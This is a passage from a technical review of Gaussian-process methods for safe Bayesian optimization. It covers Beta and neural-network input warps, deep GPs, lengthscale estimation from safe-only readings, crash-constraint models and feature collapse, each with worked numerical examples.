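| First-size steps to cross the range | 42 | 17 | 2 |

The milder warp reduces the number of steps from 42 to 17. Some of its effect is wasted, because the effective lengthscale stays at or below 0.1 from x = 0.3 to x = 0.7 even if the cliff occupies only a twentieth of the range.

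The lower rows show that stretching one region compresses others, because the warp must run from 0 to 1 and so has an average slope of one. In a compressed region, the effective lengthscale is longer than ℓ and the GP's posterior variance is smaller. With a = b = 5 and ℓ = 0.12, one noise-free reading of 1 at x = 0 leaves a standard deviation of 0.16 at x = 0.2, compared with 0.96 without the warp. The lower confidence bound at x = 0.2 is 0.67, so the rule certifies that point. If the function had a second cliff at x = 0.15, the learner would go over it. With a = b = 314, the interval from 0 to 0.4 occupies less than a millionth of the warped range, so a single reading there removes almost all uncertainty about the rest of the interval.

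The Beta warp cannot be steep at two separate places in the interior of the range, so no choice of parameters can stretch the inputs around two cliffs there. When a and b are both above 1, the slope peaks at a single point and declines on either side. With other values, the warp can be steep at both ends of the range.

### Beta warps in 2026

Recent implementations often keep the warp even milder. *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses a trained warp as a baseline. Its formula is the Kumaraswamy function, 1 − (1 − xᵃ)ᵇ, which closely resembles the Beta warp but is easier to compute. After each round of readings, the baseline starts from no warp and adjusts a and b to maximize the marginal likelihood, holding the lengthscales fixed. Both parameters must stay between 0.2 and 3, which limits the slope at mid-interval to about 1.8.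 The baseline also uses the single best-fitting warp instead of averaging over many.

Ketabati Augustinsson and Bridges (2026), in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Finite-Library Input-Warped Kernels*, allow stronger warps. Their algorithm chooses from a finite list of Beta warps as readings arrive. On a function whose steep part they had compressed, it selected a = 28 and b = 8.1, close to the built-in values of 25.1 and 8.1. The selected warp has a maximum slope of about 5.8.

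They compared the algorithm with an unwarped GP in single runs on four artificial problems and measured the gap between the value at the last trial and the best possible value. On the three problems designed to require warping, it reduced the gap from about 0.4 to 0.02, from 0.04 to 0.007 and from 0.3 to 0.00008. On the fourth, which suited a stationary kernel, the gap rose from 0.0001 to 0.001. The algorithm had chosen an unnecessary warp (a = 4.1, b = 2.1) that compresses the left side of the range, and it explored that side too little. In a safe learner, the same mistake would make the error band too narrow on the left.

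The main contribution of the paper is a guarantee that the average gap shrinks to zero over time even though the warp depends on the data. Its proof includes a statement that bears directly on safety. With probability 1 − δ, the true function lies inside the error band of every warp in the list, at all inputs and after every trial, so it does not matter how the algorithm picks among them. The squared multiplier for that band is

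2C² + 300 Γₜ log³(tN/δ),

where N is the number of warps, t the number of the trial, Γₜ a measure of how much t readings can reveal, and C an upper limit on the function's norm under every warp in the list. With measurement noise of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the second term alone pushes the multiplier above 250 at the first trial, even with a single warp. C also has to cover the warps that fit badly. If the list includes the unwarped Matérn 5/2 kernel, C must be at least 182 for the tanh drop with w = ℓ/20, although a suitable warp would make the norm far smaller. The guarantee shows that a learned warp and a valid error band are compatible, but a safe learner using this band would hardly move.

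### Diagonal boundaries

Warping each input separately can only stretch space along the axes, but many safety boundaries run diagonally, because two gains that are harmless on their own can destabilize a machine when both are high.

*Gradient-enhancement and Gradient Predictions for Deep Gaussian Process Modeling of Expensive Computer Experiments* (Booth, 2025) uses a "plateau" test function with this shape. The function depends only on the sum of its two inputs, which each range from −2 to 2. It falls from 0.95 to −0.95 within a diagonal strip 0.67 wide and is almost flat on both sides.

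The slope of a Beta warp of the first input depends on that input alone. A warp that stretches the input near one value therefore shortens the lengthscale along a whole vertical band, most of which lies on the plateaus. The diagonal strip crosses a wide range of values of the first input, so the band misses the rest of the strip. To cover the whole strip, both warps would have to stretch almost everything, which is the same as using a short lengthscale throughout. One-input warps also can't represent a function that changes quickly across the diagonal and not at all along it, whereas the matrices of Paciorek and Schervish can tilt to follow a diagonal.

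Sampson and Guttorp's original deformation does not have this restriction, because it moves each point of the map according to both coordinates. However, it requires the user to learn a function of several inputs instead of two numbers per input.

### Deep Gaussian processes

A deep Gaussian process treats the warping function as unknown and gives it a GP prior. In the usual two-layer version, each new coordinate is a random function of all the original inputs, drawn from a GP, and a second GP with a stationary kernel maps the new coordinates to the output. Booth and colleagues trace the construction to a 2003 paper by Alexandra Schmidt and Anthony O'Hagan, ten years before machine learning researchers reinvented it and gave it its current name. Deep kernel learning uses a neural network to compute the new coordinates instead.

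Booth illustrates the method with a smooth step in one dimension, using five readings spread over the range. A stationary GP predicted the step inaccurately and with too much confidence. The deep GP learned warps that stretch the middle and compress the two flat parts, which improved both its predictions and its error bars. The readings covered both sides of the step, which a safe learner's readings would not.

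The posterior distribution of the warp has no closed form, so Booth samples from it by elliptical slice sampling. In each round, the sampler draws a random warp from the prior, mixes it with the current warp and checks how well the mixture fits the readings. If the fit is too poor, the sampler moves the mixture closer to the current warp and checks again, repeating until the fit is acceptable. The chain starts from the identity warp, so the model is initially stationary.

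Each sampled warp gives a mean and standard deviation at a new input. The combined variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means, so the band widens where the means differ, as it does with sampled lengthscale functions.

The certification rule needs care here because averaging over many warps generally gives a prediction that is not Gaussian. Suppose 95 per cent of the sampled functions have the value 1 at an untried input and 5 per cent have the value −1. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.44, so the lower bound with c = 2 is 0.03 and the point is certified. With a Gaussian prediction, a certified point has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe, but when the sampled values are all either 1 or −1, that chance can be as high as 5.3 per cent. Counting the sampled functions that are negative would give the probability directly.

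Deep GP warps need not be one-to-one, either. A warp that folds back on itself can give two distant inputs the same new coordinates, and a reading at one then removes all of the model's uncertainty about the other. Averaging over sampled warps helps only if they fold in different places. Booth and colleagues mention a variant that forces the warps to always increase, but it warps each input separately and so cannot follow diagonals.

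### Sampling the warp or approximating it

Sampling becomes slow with more than a few hundred readings, so much machine learning software instead uses variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. The usual family treats the layers of the deep GP as independent.

Ustyuzhaninov, Bodin and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional uncertainty in deep Gaussian processes*, show why assuming independent layers removes uncertainty. Their toy example has three layers, each of which either leaves its input unchanged or flips its sign, and the data require the output to equal the input. The four combinations with zero or two flips all fit perfectly, so the true posterior spreads over them. If each layer flipped at random, independently of the others, some combinations would have one or three flips and contradict the data. Independent layers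 can fit every time only if each one always flips or never does.

The same happens with continuous warps. If the approximation treats the layers as independent, any spread in the warp carries through the outer function into the predictions, even at inputs where the readings are known exactly. To fit nearly noise-free data, the approximation therefore has to make the warp almost fixed. This leaves an ordinary GP with one fixed warp, and its error band no longer reflects uncertainty about where the steep part lies. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) reports the same collapse and finds that an approximation linking the layers keeps a much broader range of warps.

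Experiments with small data sets favour sampling. Booth compared the two approaches on three sharply varying test functions, including the diagonal plateau, with 30 repetitions each. Sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty scores on all three. Booth and colleagues report that they could sometimes tune variational software until its predictions were as accurate as those from sampling, but its uncertainty estimates remained distinctly worse. The Hubble drag comparison also favoured sampling.

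Chang and Sung (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Efficient Deep Gaussian Process Surrogates via Mini-Batch Latent MAP Estimation*, testing five deep GP programs on ten functions with 100 to 100,000 readings. Full sampling did exceptionally well on one of the two functions they singled out for abrupt changes and was highly competitive on the other, but it was less competitive on several smoother ones. They shortened its sampling runs to save time, which may have hurt its results. On satellite drag data with 10,000 readings, full sampling took more than 200 minutes, compared with a few minutes for the fastest variational program.

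Chang and Sung's own method uses the single most probable warp, and it was among the best on most problems, including on a score that takes uncertainty into account. They acknowledge that it ignores uncertainty about the warp at the training inputs. This omission matters less with thousands of readings spread over the whole range, because the data determine the warp well. The score is also an average over test inputs, which can hide overconfidence in a narrow strip. With 30 readings, the warp is very uncertain and sampling is practical, so there is little reason to use either shortcut in safe learning.

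Ready-made software is easier to find for input warping than for kernels with a changing lengthscale. The R package deepgp and the Python package dgpsi sample the warps, and deepgp offers squared exponential and Matérn 5/2 kernels. The Python libraries GPflux and GPyTorch provide variational versions. Users who pick a library for convenience may therefore get the variational approximation, which understates uncertainty, without deliberately choosing it.

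### Transforming the output instead

Taking the logarithm of a cost is also called warping, but it changes the measured values, not the distances between inputs. It suits functions that are steep because their values become very large, such as the cost of a controller near instability. For the one-gain controller with a cost limit of 10, the safety function can be ln 10 − ln J instead of 10 − J. The logarithm preserves order, so the same gains are safe under both definitions.

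| Gain f | −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − J | 8.4 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 4.7 | −0.3 | −41 |
| ln 10 − ln J | 1.86 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −1.62 |

The change in cost between gains of 0 and 0.09 is about 700 times the change between −0.7 and −0.5 on the original scale, and about 54 times on the logarithmic scale. That ratio would still be a problem for a stationary kernel, but a much smaller one. Taking the logarithm also makes the measurement error larger where the cost is low, if the error in the cost itself is the same everywhere, so a GP with one noise level no longer describes it correctly.

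Taking the logarithm of the outputs does not help when a function drops abruptly from one plateau to another. Any order-preserving transformation maps plateaus at 1 and −1 to two other values, but the strip of inputs between the plateaus stays just as narrow. Such a boundary needs a change in the inputs or the kernel, while a cost that grows rapidly near instability may benefit from warping both the inputs and the outputs.

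## Learning a changing lengthscale from safe observations only

Changing lengthscales and warps protect a learner only if the lengthscale is short where the safety function is steep, and a cautious learner has no readings there. All its trials fall on the safe side, which may be flat up to the steep boundary. Booth and colleagues warn that non-stationary behaviour stays hidden "without enough training data in the right places", and they recommend taking more readings across boundaries where a function changes abruptly. That works for a computer simulation, but a safe learner must avoid readings beyond the boundary.

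### Ten readings on a plateau

The plateau function shows how much this matters. It equals 1 up to x = 0.2, crosses zero at 0.225 and stays at −1 from 0.25 onwards. Suppose a learner has taken ten readings at x = 0, 0.02, ..., 0.18, which alternate between 0.98 and 1.02, with a noise standard deviation of 0.02. The table compares five assumptions about the lengthscale, all with the squared exponential form and a prior variance of one. The likelihood column gives the log marginal likelihood without its constant term, and the last three columns describe the prediction at x = 0.3, where the true value is −1.

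| Assumed lengthscale | Log likelihood | Mean | Standard deviation | Lower bound (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 everywhere | 11.7 | 0.22 | 0.99 | −1.76 |
| 1 everywhere | 26.4 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Infinite | 28.6 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.99 |
| 1 up to x = 0.18, then 0.05 (Gibbs kernel) | 26.4 | 0.30 | 0.94 | −1.59 |
| 0.05, after the warp w(x) = x³ | 26.9 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.60 |

Among the stationary kernels in the first three rows, the readings are about 2.5 million times more probable with a lengthscale of 1 than with 0.05, and even more probable with an infinite lengthscale. A learner that refits its kernel would therefore choose a long lengthscale, and its prediction at x = 0.3 would be wrong by more than 300 standard deviations.

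Karvonen and Oates (2022) prove in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* that this problem is general. If two or more noise-free readings all differ from the prior mean by the same constant, the maximum-likelihood lengthscale is infinite and the predicted variance is zero everywhere. The result covers Matérn kernels, and the squared exponential kernel in one dimension. Estimating the prior variance or a trend at the same time does not help, and neither does replacing the marginal likelihood with leave-one-out cross-validation. They give several examples of where such data arise, including Bayesian optimization in a region where the function is constant.

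Measurement noise keeps the variance above zero, but only slightly. With an infinite lengthscale and ten readings, the standard deviation at every input is roughly the noise level divided by √10. In a numerical test with three readings, Karvonen and Oates found that the best lengthscale was still infinite if the assumed noise was large enough, and that less noise was needed when the readings were closer to constant.

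A prior on the lengthscale can keep the estimate finite if its density falls fast enough at large values. For ten readings and the Matérn 3/2 kernel, their theorem requires the density to fall faster than ℓ⁻¹⁵. They call this approach rather arbitrary, because the choice of prior then determines the estimate. The only good remedy they know of is a non-stationary kernel, though they suspect that some non-stationary kernels have the same problem.

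### The lengthscale beyond the last reading

The Gibbs kernel, whose lengthscale varies with position, fails in a different way. The marginal likelihood depends only on the kernel's values between pairs of tested inputs. For the Gibbs kernel, each value depends on the distance between the two inputs and the lengthscale at each of them, so the marginal likelihood does not depend on the lengthscale anywhere else.

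The second and fourth rows of the table therefore have the same likelihood, since both use a lengthscale of 1 at all ten tested inputs and differ only beyond x = 0.18. The lower bound at x = 0.3 is 0.92 in one row, which certifies the point as safe, and −1.59 in the other, which does not. More readings on the plateau cannot show which is right. A kernel that divides the input space into regions has the same problem, because any border beyond the last reading leaves all the data in one region.

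Away from the readings, the estimated lengthscale depends on the prior on the lengthscale function. Suppose log ℓ(x) has a GP prior, as in the method of Heinonen and colleagues, with a typical ℓ of 0.1, and the readings have established that ℓ = 1 at x = 0.18. If log ℓ varies over a distance of 0.5, the most likely lengthscale at x = 0.3 is 0.94. If it varies over a distance of 0.05, the most likely lengthscale there is 0.11. The user chose that distance, and the flat readings provide almost no evidence about it.

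### A warp fitted on one side

With a two-parameter warp, the readings do affect the untested side, and this can be worse. The Beta warp with b = 1 is the power function w(x) = xᵃ. Suppose an engineer sets the base lengthscale to 0.05, roughly what the cliff requires, and fits a to the readings. Because the readings are constant, the likelihood is higher for warps that squeeze the tested inputs together. The log likelihood rises from 11.7 with no warp to 26.9 at a = 3, and the default prior of Snoek and colleagues offsets only 0.8 of that 15.2 gain.

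The same exponent also compresses the inputs around the cliff. At x = 0.225 the effective lengthscale is 0.33 instead of 0.05, and the learner certifies x = 0.3 with a lower bound of 0.60. The prediction there is wrong by about 11 standard deviations. The fitted warp has removed the engineer's precaution where the learner has no data. Larger exponents raise the likelihood further, towards the value of 28.6 for an infinite lengthscale. Averaging over warps helps only if warps that become steep near x = 0.2 keep a reasonable share of the probability.

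Simple parametric forms work well when readings cover both sides of a jump. In *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes*, Mohammadi, Challenor and colleagues (2019) fitted a step function in two dimensions with 20 readings and in five dimensions with 50, spread evenly over the whole input space. They tried Gibbs kernels with S-shaped lengthscale functions, S-shaped warps, and a kernel derived from an infinitely wide neural network. All of these can represent a sudden change with few parameters, and the standard kernels had the largest errors.

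However, the models already contained much of the information about the step. The S-shaped functions were centred at zero, exactly where the step was, and the user specified which input the step depended on. When Mohammadi and colleagues moved a step to x = 0.5, the neural-network kernel fitted it poorly until they added a parameter for its location. The fitted location was 0.457, and estimating it required readings on both sides of the step.

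### Physical knowledge and simulators

The missing information has to come from outside the safe readings, such as from a model of the machine. For the one-gain controller, instability begins at a gain of (1 − a)/b. An engineer who knows only that a lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and b between 0.9 and 1 can place the boundary between 0.10 and 0.22. A kernel could then use a short lengthscale from just below 0.10 and a long one at lower gains. Marco and colleagues, whose LQR kernels use the same kind of model, note that engineers can often get a rough one from first principles or measurements of the system. This assumes that the true parameters lie within the stated ranges. If the real a were 0.95, the boundary could be as low as 0.05.

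A simulator can provide similar information when no formula exists. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating the largest slope of an unknown function through simulation or a sensitivity analysis. For either method, the simulator has to reproduce the effect that makes the real machine fail.

Engineers can also use their knowledge to choose a better quantity to measure. In a second quadrotor experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues first defined safety by tracking error alone. The algorithm moved towards very aggressive settings, which amplified measurement noise, and they stopped the experiment after a serious crash. They then added a second safety function, 0.5 radians per second minus the highest angular velocity, because rapid oscillation is a sign of trouble. With this constraint, the search stopped expanding before it violated the limits. A safe learner can use readings of a quantity that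 changes gradually as danger approaches, but the plateau function gives it no such readings. To choose such a quantity, the engineer has to know in advance how the machine fails.

### A lower limit on the lengthscale

A user without such a model can still assume that the lengthscale is nowhere shorter than some limit. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, turn an interval of possible lengthscales, from ℓ′ to ℓ″, into one error band. The band uses the standard deviation for the shortest lengthscale, multiplied by

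√(ℓ″/ℓ′) · (c₀ + 2‖y‖/τ),

where c₀ is the multiplier for a known lengthscale, ‖y‖ the square root of the sum of squared readings and τ the noise standard deviation. With several inputs, the ratio becomes a product of one ratio per input. The last term allows for the difference between the means that different lengthscales would predict. With lengthscales from 0.05 to 1 and the ten plateau readings, the multiplier exceeds 1,400. Capone and colleagues allow a smaller last term when a check shows that the means are close, and they report that their bound did significantly better in experiments than a single fitted lengthscale or an average over many.

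Their method chooses the interval from the data, so that it contains the true lengthscale with high posterior probability. They recognise that long and short lengthscales often explain a small data set equally well, and the interval is meant to include both. On a plateau, however, the long lengthscale fits much better. If the prior gives lengthscales 0.05 and 1 equal weight, then after the ten readings the posterior weight of 0.05 is less than one millionth that of 1, and the interval would almost certainly exclude 0.05. The guarantee also assumes that the function is a random draw from a GP with a stationary kernel, which makes a long plateau followed by a cliff extremely unlikely.

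*No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) notes that data can never rule out a narrow bump between the tested points. Its algorithm gradually shortens the lengthscales regardless of the readings, so that the search eventually finds such bumps. Capone and colleagues consider this unsuitable for safety-critical use. A safe learner needs the shortest lengthscale for its first steps, but this algorithm starts with the longest.

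The engineer would therefore have to set the limit. According to Stenger and colleagues, many published experiments already work this way, usually with a Matérn 3/2 kernel and short, fixed lengthscales. They cite a 2019 report by Wischnewski and colleagues of violations caused by wrong GP parameters, and add that it is not always clear how to set these parameters for a truly unknown function.

A fixed limit also removes most of the benefit of a non-stationary kernel. Even if the learner assumes the short lengthscale only in untested areas and a long one wherever readings show the function to be flat, it still crosses the plateau in short steps, because every part of the plateau is untested when the learner first approaches it. To take long steps safely, the learner needs a reason to assume that the function is flat ahead, and its own readings cannot provide one.

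### Data from related systems

Earlier experiments on similar machines may include readings from the far side of a boundary. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) use such data to choose the kernel's variance and lengthscale. They look for the settings that give the narrowest error intervals that still contain the measurements as often as they should, then train a neural-network prior on the same data. On test functions and a high-precision motion system, the resulting priors helped safe optimizers converge faster without compromising safety.

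The method assumes that the earlier functions are representative of the new one, for example that all are independent draws from the same random process. If a heavier load or a worn part has moved the boundary, the old data put the short lengthscale in the wrong place. The data may also come from earlier safe optimization sessions, as Rothfuss and colleagues mention, and those sessions would have avoided the boundary too. Intervals tested only on plateau readings could then look both reliable and narrow, even with a lengthscale that is far too long.

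Data from collaborators also do not remove the need to choose a lengthscale. Castell Blasco and Bouton started their antenna tuning with collaborators' readings. When they repeated a test with a longer lengthscale, which encourages longer steps, these readings still reduced the number of trials. But a longer step may be unsafe if the safety function varies faster than the lengthscale assumes.

### Tolerated failures

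If the operator can tolerate a few failures, the learner can obtain the missing evidence directly. Suppose the learner tries x = 0.3 after its ten plateau readings and learns only that the trial failed, meaning the value was below zero. This result lowers the log likelihood of a lengthscale of 1 by about 390 and that of 0.05 by less than 1. It therefore outweighs the log-likelihood lead of 14.7 that the ten safe readings gave the longer lengthscale.

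Some methods let the user specify how many failures are acceptable. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, compare this to a child learning to ride a bicycle, for whom a few falls are acceptable if they make learning faster. Their algorithm adjusts how much risk it takes based on a given budget of failures.

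*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* sets a tolerated failure rate and adjusts the multiplier c after every trial. According to *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), c depends on a running score that rises after a failure and falls slightly after each safe trial. This controls the failure rate over a whole run even if the kernel is wrong, but it does not locate the boundary. On a plateau, a long series of safe trials narrows the band just before the learner reaches the cliff.

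### The crash-constraint model

Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, build a GP that learns where failures occur even though a failed trial returns no measurement. They assume a quantity h(x), such as a motor current, that the robot can measure when a trial succeeds. The trial fails when h(x) exceeds a threshold t, which nobody knows in advance. Each kind of outcome has its own likelihood:

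- success with reading y: the usual Gaussian density of y around h(x) if h(x) ≤ t, and zero otherwise
- failure: one if h(x) ≥ t, and zero otherwise.

A failure therefore shows only that h(x) is above the threshold, not by how much. Using it this way avoids the fixed penalty that designers usually assign to failed trials. Suppose h(x) has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 1. After a failure at x, the mean there rises to 1.53 and the standard deviation falls to 0.45. At a nearby setting where the value of h has a prior correlation of 0.9 with h(x), the predicted chance of success drops from 84 to 26 per cent.

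The exact posterior is no longer Gaussian, so the model uses a Gaussian approximation with closely matching mean and variance. After every trial, the algorithm estimates the threshold together with the kernel's lengthscale and variance. The threshold must be above the highest reading from any successful trial. To choose the next trial, the algorithm multiplies the expected improvement in performance by the probability of success, so it can choose a risky setting if the expected improvement is large enough.

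The kernel is a stationary Matérn 5/2, so the model still has one lengthscale for flat and steep parts. The unknown threshold also makes failures harder to interpret. In the plateau example, the model could fit a failure at x = 0.3 by placing the threshold just beyond the plateau's values, without shortening the lengthscale. It would then be too cautious on the plateau and still not represent the cliff.

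Marco and colleagues tested the algorithm on three standard functions with two, six and ten inputs. A product of sine waves divided each input space into equal blocks, half of them safe. The researchers ran each method 100 times on each function, with 100 trials per run. The table gives the average percentage of safe trials.

| Method | 2 inputs | 6 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimizer with penalties for failure (three versions) | 69–70 | 64–65 | 50–53 |
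| Crash-constraint model | 79 | 69 | 78 |
| Constrained optimizer that knows the threshold | 75 | 48 | 93 |
| Local search with a success/failure classifier | 96 | 81 | 86 |
| SafeOpt | 100 | not run | not run |

The crash-constraint model found better settings than all three penalty methods on every function, and the best settings of any method on the six-input function. The constrained optimizer did better on the other two functions, but it was given the true threshold and a measurement even when a trial failed. SafeOpt had no failures on the two-input problem because it never left its initial safe block, and it was too slow to run on the others. The crash-constraint model's estimates of the threshold were off by about 5 per cent of the constraint's range. The sine constraint is smooth, so these tests did not include a cliff.

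The researchers then used the algorithm to teach Solo, a lightweight four-legged robot, to jump as high as possible. The algorithm tuned four controller gains over 50 trials. High jumps need a lot of current, and if the eight motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut the motors down and the robot crashes on landing. The researchers measured the sum of the motors' peak currents, which was available only after a successful jump.

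Ten jumps failed in one corner of the search space, where two of the gains were high. Trials 12 to 34 were mostly high jumps mixed with failures, and afterwards the algorithm moved to safer settings that generally gave lower jumps. The best gains came from trial 26. They gave an average height of 0.784 metres over ten repetitions, compared with 0.65 metres for the best manual tuning, a 34 per cent improvement when measured from the robot's resting height of 0.25 metres. These jumps drew about 104 amperes, and the model's estimate of the threshold was 112 amperes. The best settings were close to the failures, so a cautious guess at the threshold could have kept the algorithm away from them.

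Marco and colleagues intend the method for failures that are "undesired but not catastrophic". In the benchmarks, 21 to 31 per cent of its trials failed. The robot Solo could crash repeatedly and jump again, but a surgical robot or a chemical reactor might not survive the first failure. The model also learns about the boundary mainly from failures. Until the first one, it has only readings from successful trials, and on a plateau those favour the same long lengthscale as before.

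## Neural-network kernels and how distant points come to look alike

The Beta warp can stretch the interior of an input's range at only one place, and it cannot follow a diagonal boundary. Deep kernel learning (DKL) instead warps the inputs with a neural network, which can bend the input space into almost any shape. It can therefore stretch the inputs around several boundaries at once, in any direction, without their locations being specified in advance. With readings on both sides of a sudden step, DKL fits the step far better than standard kernels do. But the network can also map inputs that are far apart to nearly the same point, and the GP then gives almost no uncertainty for untested settings.

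### The deep kernel

A deep kernel has the form

k(g(x), g(x')),

where k is an ordinary stationary kernel with lengthscale ℓ and g is a neural network that turns each input into a list of numbers, called its features. Like any other warp, it gives a valid kernel. Training adjusts the network's weights together with the lengthscale, prior variance and noise level to maximize the marginal likelihood. The effective lengthscale at x is again ℓ divided by the local stretching, which is now the rate at which the features change as x changes.

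Unlike a deep Gaussian process fitted by sampling, standard deep kernel learning fits a single warp and treats it as known, so the error band doesn't include uncertainty about the warp.

In *Manifold Gaussian Processes for Regression*, Calandra, Peters and colleagues (2014) developed the idea for problems such as modeling walking robots, whose motion changes abruptly when a foot touches the ground. They wanted the network to handle the abrupt change so that the GP only had to model a smooth function of the features.

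### A step learned from 100 readings

Their simplest test used a step function equal to 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0, measured with noise of standard deviation 0.01. They drew 100 training inputs from a standard normal distribution, centred on the step, and tested the models at 500 evenly spaced points from −5 to 5. The network had one input, six hidden units and two output features, for a total of 26 weights and biases. Higher values are better in the table's two likelihood columns.

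| Model | Log marginal likelihood per training reading | Log predictive density on test points (thousandths) | Typical test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential kernel | 0.68 | −0.50 | 0.58 |
| Kernel derived from an infinitely wide network | 1.49 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Deep kernel | 2.84 | 6.34 | 0.02 |
| Deep kernel with a purely linear network | 0.68 | −0.50 | 0.58 |

The test densities are surprisingly small, perhaps because they were divided an extra time by the number of test points, 500, which would not affect the ranking. Over all 100 training readings, the deep kernel's log likelihood is 216 higher than the squared exponential's. The linear network brought no improvement because it can only rescale a single input, which the lengthscale already does.

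Calandra and colleagues note with approval that the deep kernel's uncertainty stayed small over the whole test range. But a sample of 100 from a standard bell curve most likely contains no value beyond ±3, so about 40 per cent of the test range probably had no readings. The uncertainty stayed small there because each of the network's units outputs a number between 0 and 1 that levels off for large inputs, so x = 3 and x = 5 can have almost identical features. The GP then treats a reading near x = 3 as if it were also a reading near x = 5.

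The confidence was justified here because the function is flat as far as x = 5. The squared exponential GP probably made much of its error at large positive x, where it falls back to its prior mean of zero. The test therefore favoured the deep kernel, whose predictions stay level beyond the data. If there had been a second step at x = 4, the deep kernel's predictions beyond that step would have been confident but wrong.

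A second test shows why the method appeals to people who face diagonal boundaries. The researchers took a function with two narrow valleys and rotated it by 45 degrees, so that the valleys ran diagonally across the two inputs. After training on 400 points, the squared exponential GP had a typical test error of 0.015, compared with 0.00006 for the deep kernel GP.

When there were few training points near the jump in the step function, the deep kernel sometimes placed the jump slightly to one side of its true position. Calandra and colleagues attribute this to overfitting of the network. They would prefer to average over possible positions, but say that this has no closed-form solution. *Active Learning for Manifold Gaussian Process Regression* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the warning about overfitting. Its method uses a network of the same size and selects training points from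 the whole input range, which a safe learner could not do.

### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, a network maps inputs that are far apart to nearly the same features. The posterior variance depends on distances between features, so the model is nearly as certain about an untried input as about tested inputs with similar features.

Suppose 100 tested inputs all have the same features, the prior variance is 1 and the noise standard deviation τ is 0.1. Every correlation is then 1, and the formula for the posterior variance reduces to

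σ² = τ² / (100 + τ²) ≈ 0.0001.

The standard deviation is therefore about 0.01 at any input the network maps there, wherever that input lies in the original space. If the readings average 1, the lower confidence bound with c = 2 is 0.98. If the true value at the untried input is −1, the prediction is wrong by 200 standard deviations.

In this example the rule certifies any input whose features lie within 0.47 lengthscales of the shared ones, so the features do not have to coincide. The distance is the same as for a single reading of 1 under a stationary kernel, but it now applies to the features, and a user cannot tell from the original settings how far apart two inputs are in feature space.

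The usual checks can miss feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that likelihood on a test set doesn't reveal it, because the test points come from the same region as the training data. Measurement noise can also hide it. In the example, the standard deviation for a new noisy measurement is 0.1005, almost all of it noise. Intervals for measurements would therefore look reasonable, even though the GP's uncertainty about the function itself is only 0.01. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) describes this masking effect. Its training objective leaves out the noise, and the paper speculates that this may have discouraged collapse.

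### Why training draws inputs together

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace the problem to the marginal likelihood. An earlier result shows that the data-fit term equals −n/2 at the optimum for n readings, so a network can improve the likelihood only through the determinant term. That term grows as the tested inputs move closer together in feature space. If two inputs have identical features and the estimated noise goes to zero, the likelihood grows without limit.

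The reward can be large on a plateau. For example, 100 readings might average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, equal to the assumed noise. If the network keeps all the inputs far enough apart that their values are uncorrelated, the data-fit term is about −50 and the determinant term is −0.5. If it maps them all to the same features, the data-fit term is still about −50, but the determinant term rises to 226. A stationary kernel can achieve the same increase only with a very long lengthscale everywhere, whereas a network can map just the inputs whose readings agree to similar features and keep the others apart.

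The proof covers only tested inputs. The marginal likelihood has no term for untested inputs, so training does not directly reward or penalize the network for where it maps them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use experiments to support the claim that far-away inputs end up on training features. In one, a network that learned to separate two clusters of points in a plane mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a marked point from an empty part of the plane landed among the features of one cluster. In another, the training data formed two interlocking crescents, and an ordinary deep kernel classified points with certainty even far from both.

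They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of objects, and tested them on both CIFAR-10 images and pictures of house numbers. A good model should be less certain about the house numbers. The score is the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty than a random CIFAR-10 test image, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Two existing deep kernel methods scored 0.498 and 0.876 with an ordinary network, and 0.959 and 0.958 with a network designed to preserve distances.

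This comparison overstates the effect of preserving distances, because the two networks also had different architectures. An ordinary classifier with the second architecture, without a GP or any constraint, scored 0.932.

### Networks that preserve distances

The remedy in these experiments is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch distances. A map g is bi-Lipschitz if there are positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

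L₁ ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖g(x) − g(x')‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x'‖.

The lower limit prevents feature collapse, and the upper limit prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, obtain both limits from a common type of network. A residual block adds a correction r(x) to its input, so its output is x + r(x). If the correction can stretch distances by at most a factor α below 1, the block as a whole changes any distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α. A chain of m such blocks therefore satisfies

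L₁ = (1 − α)ᵐ and L₂ = (1 + α)ᵐ.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) uses spectral normalization to keep α small. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. After each training step, SNGP estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen bound. The model adds a GP with a squared exponential kernel on top of the features.

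The lower limit weakens quickly with more blocks or a larger α. The table applies the formula to a base lengthscale of 1.

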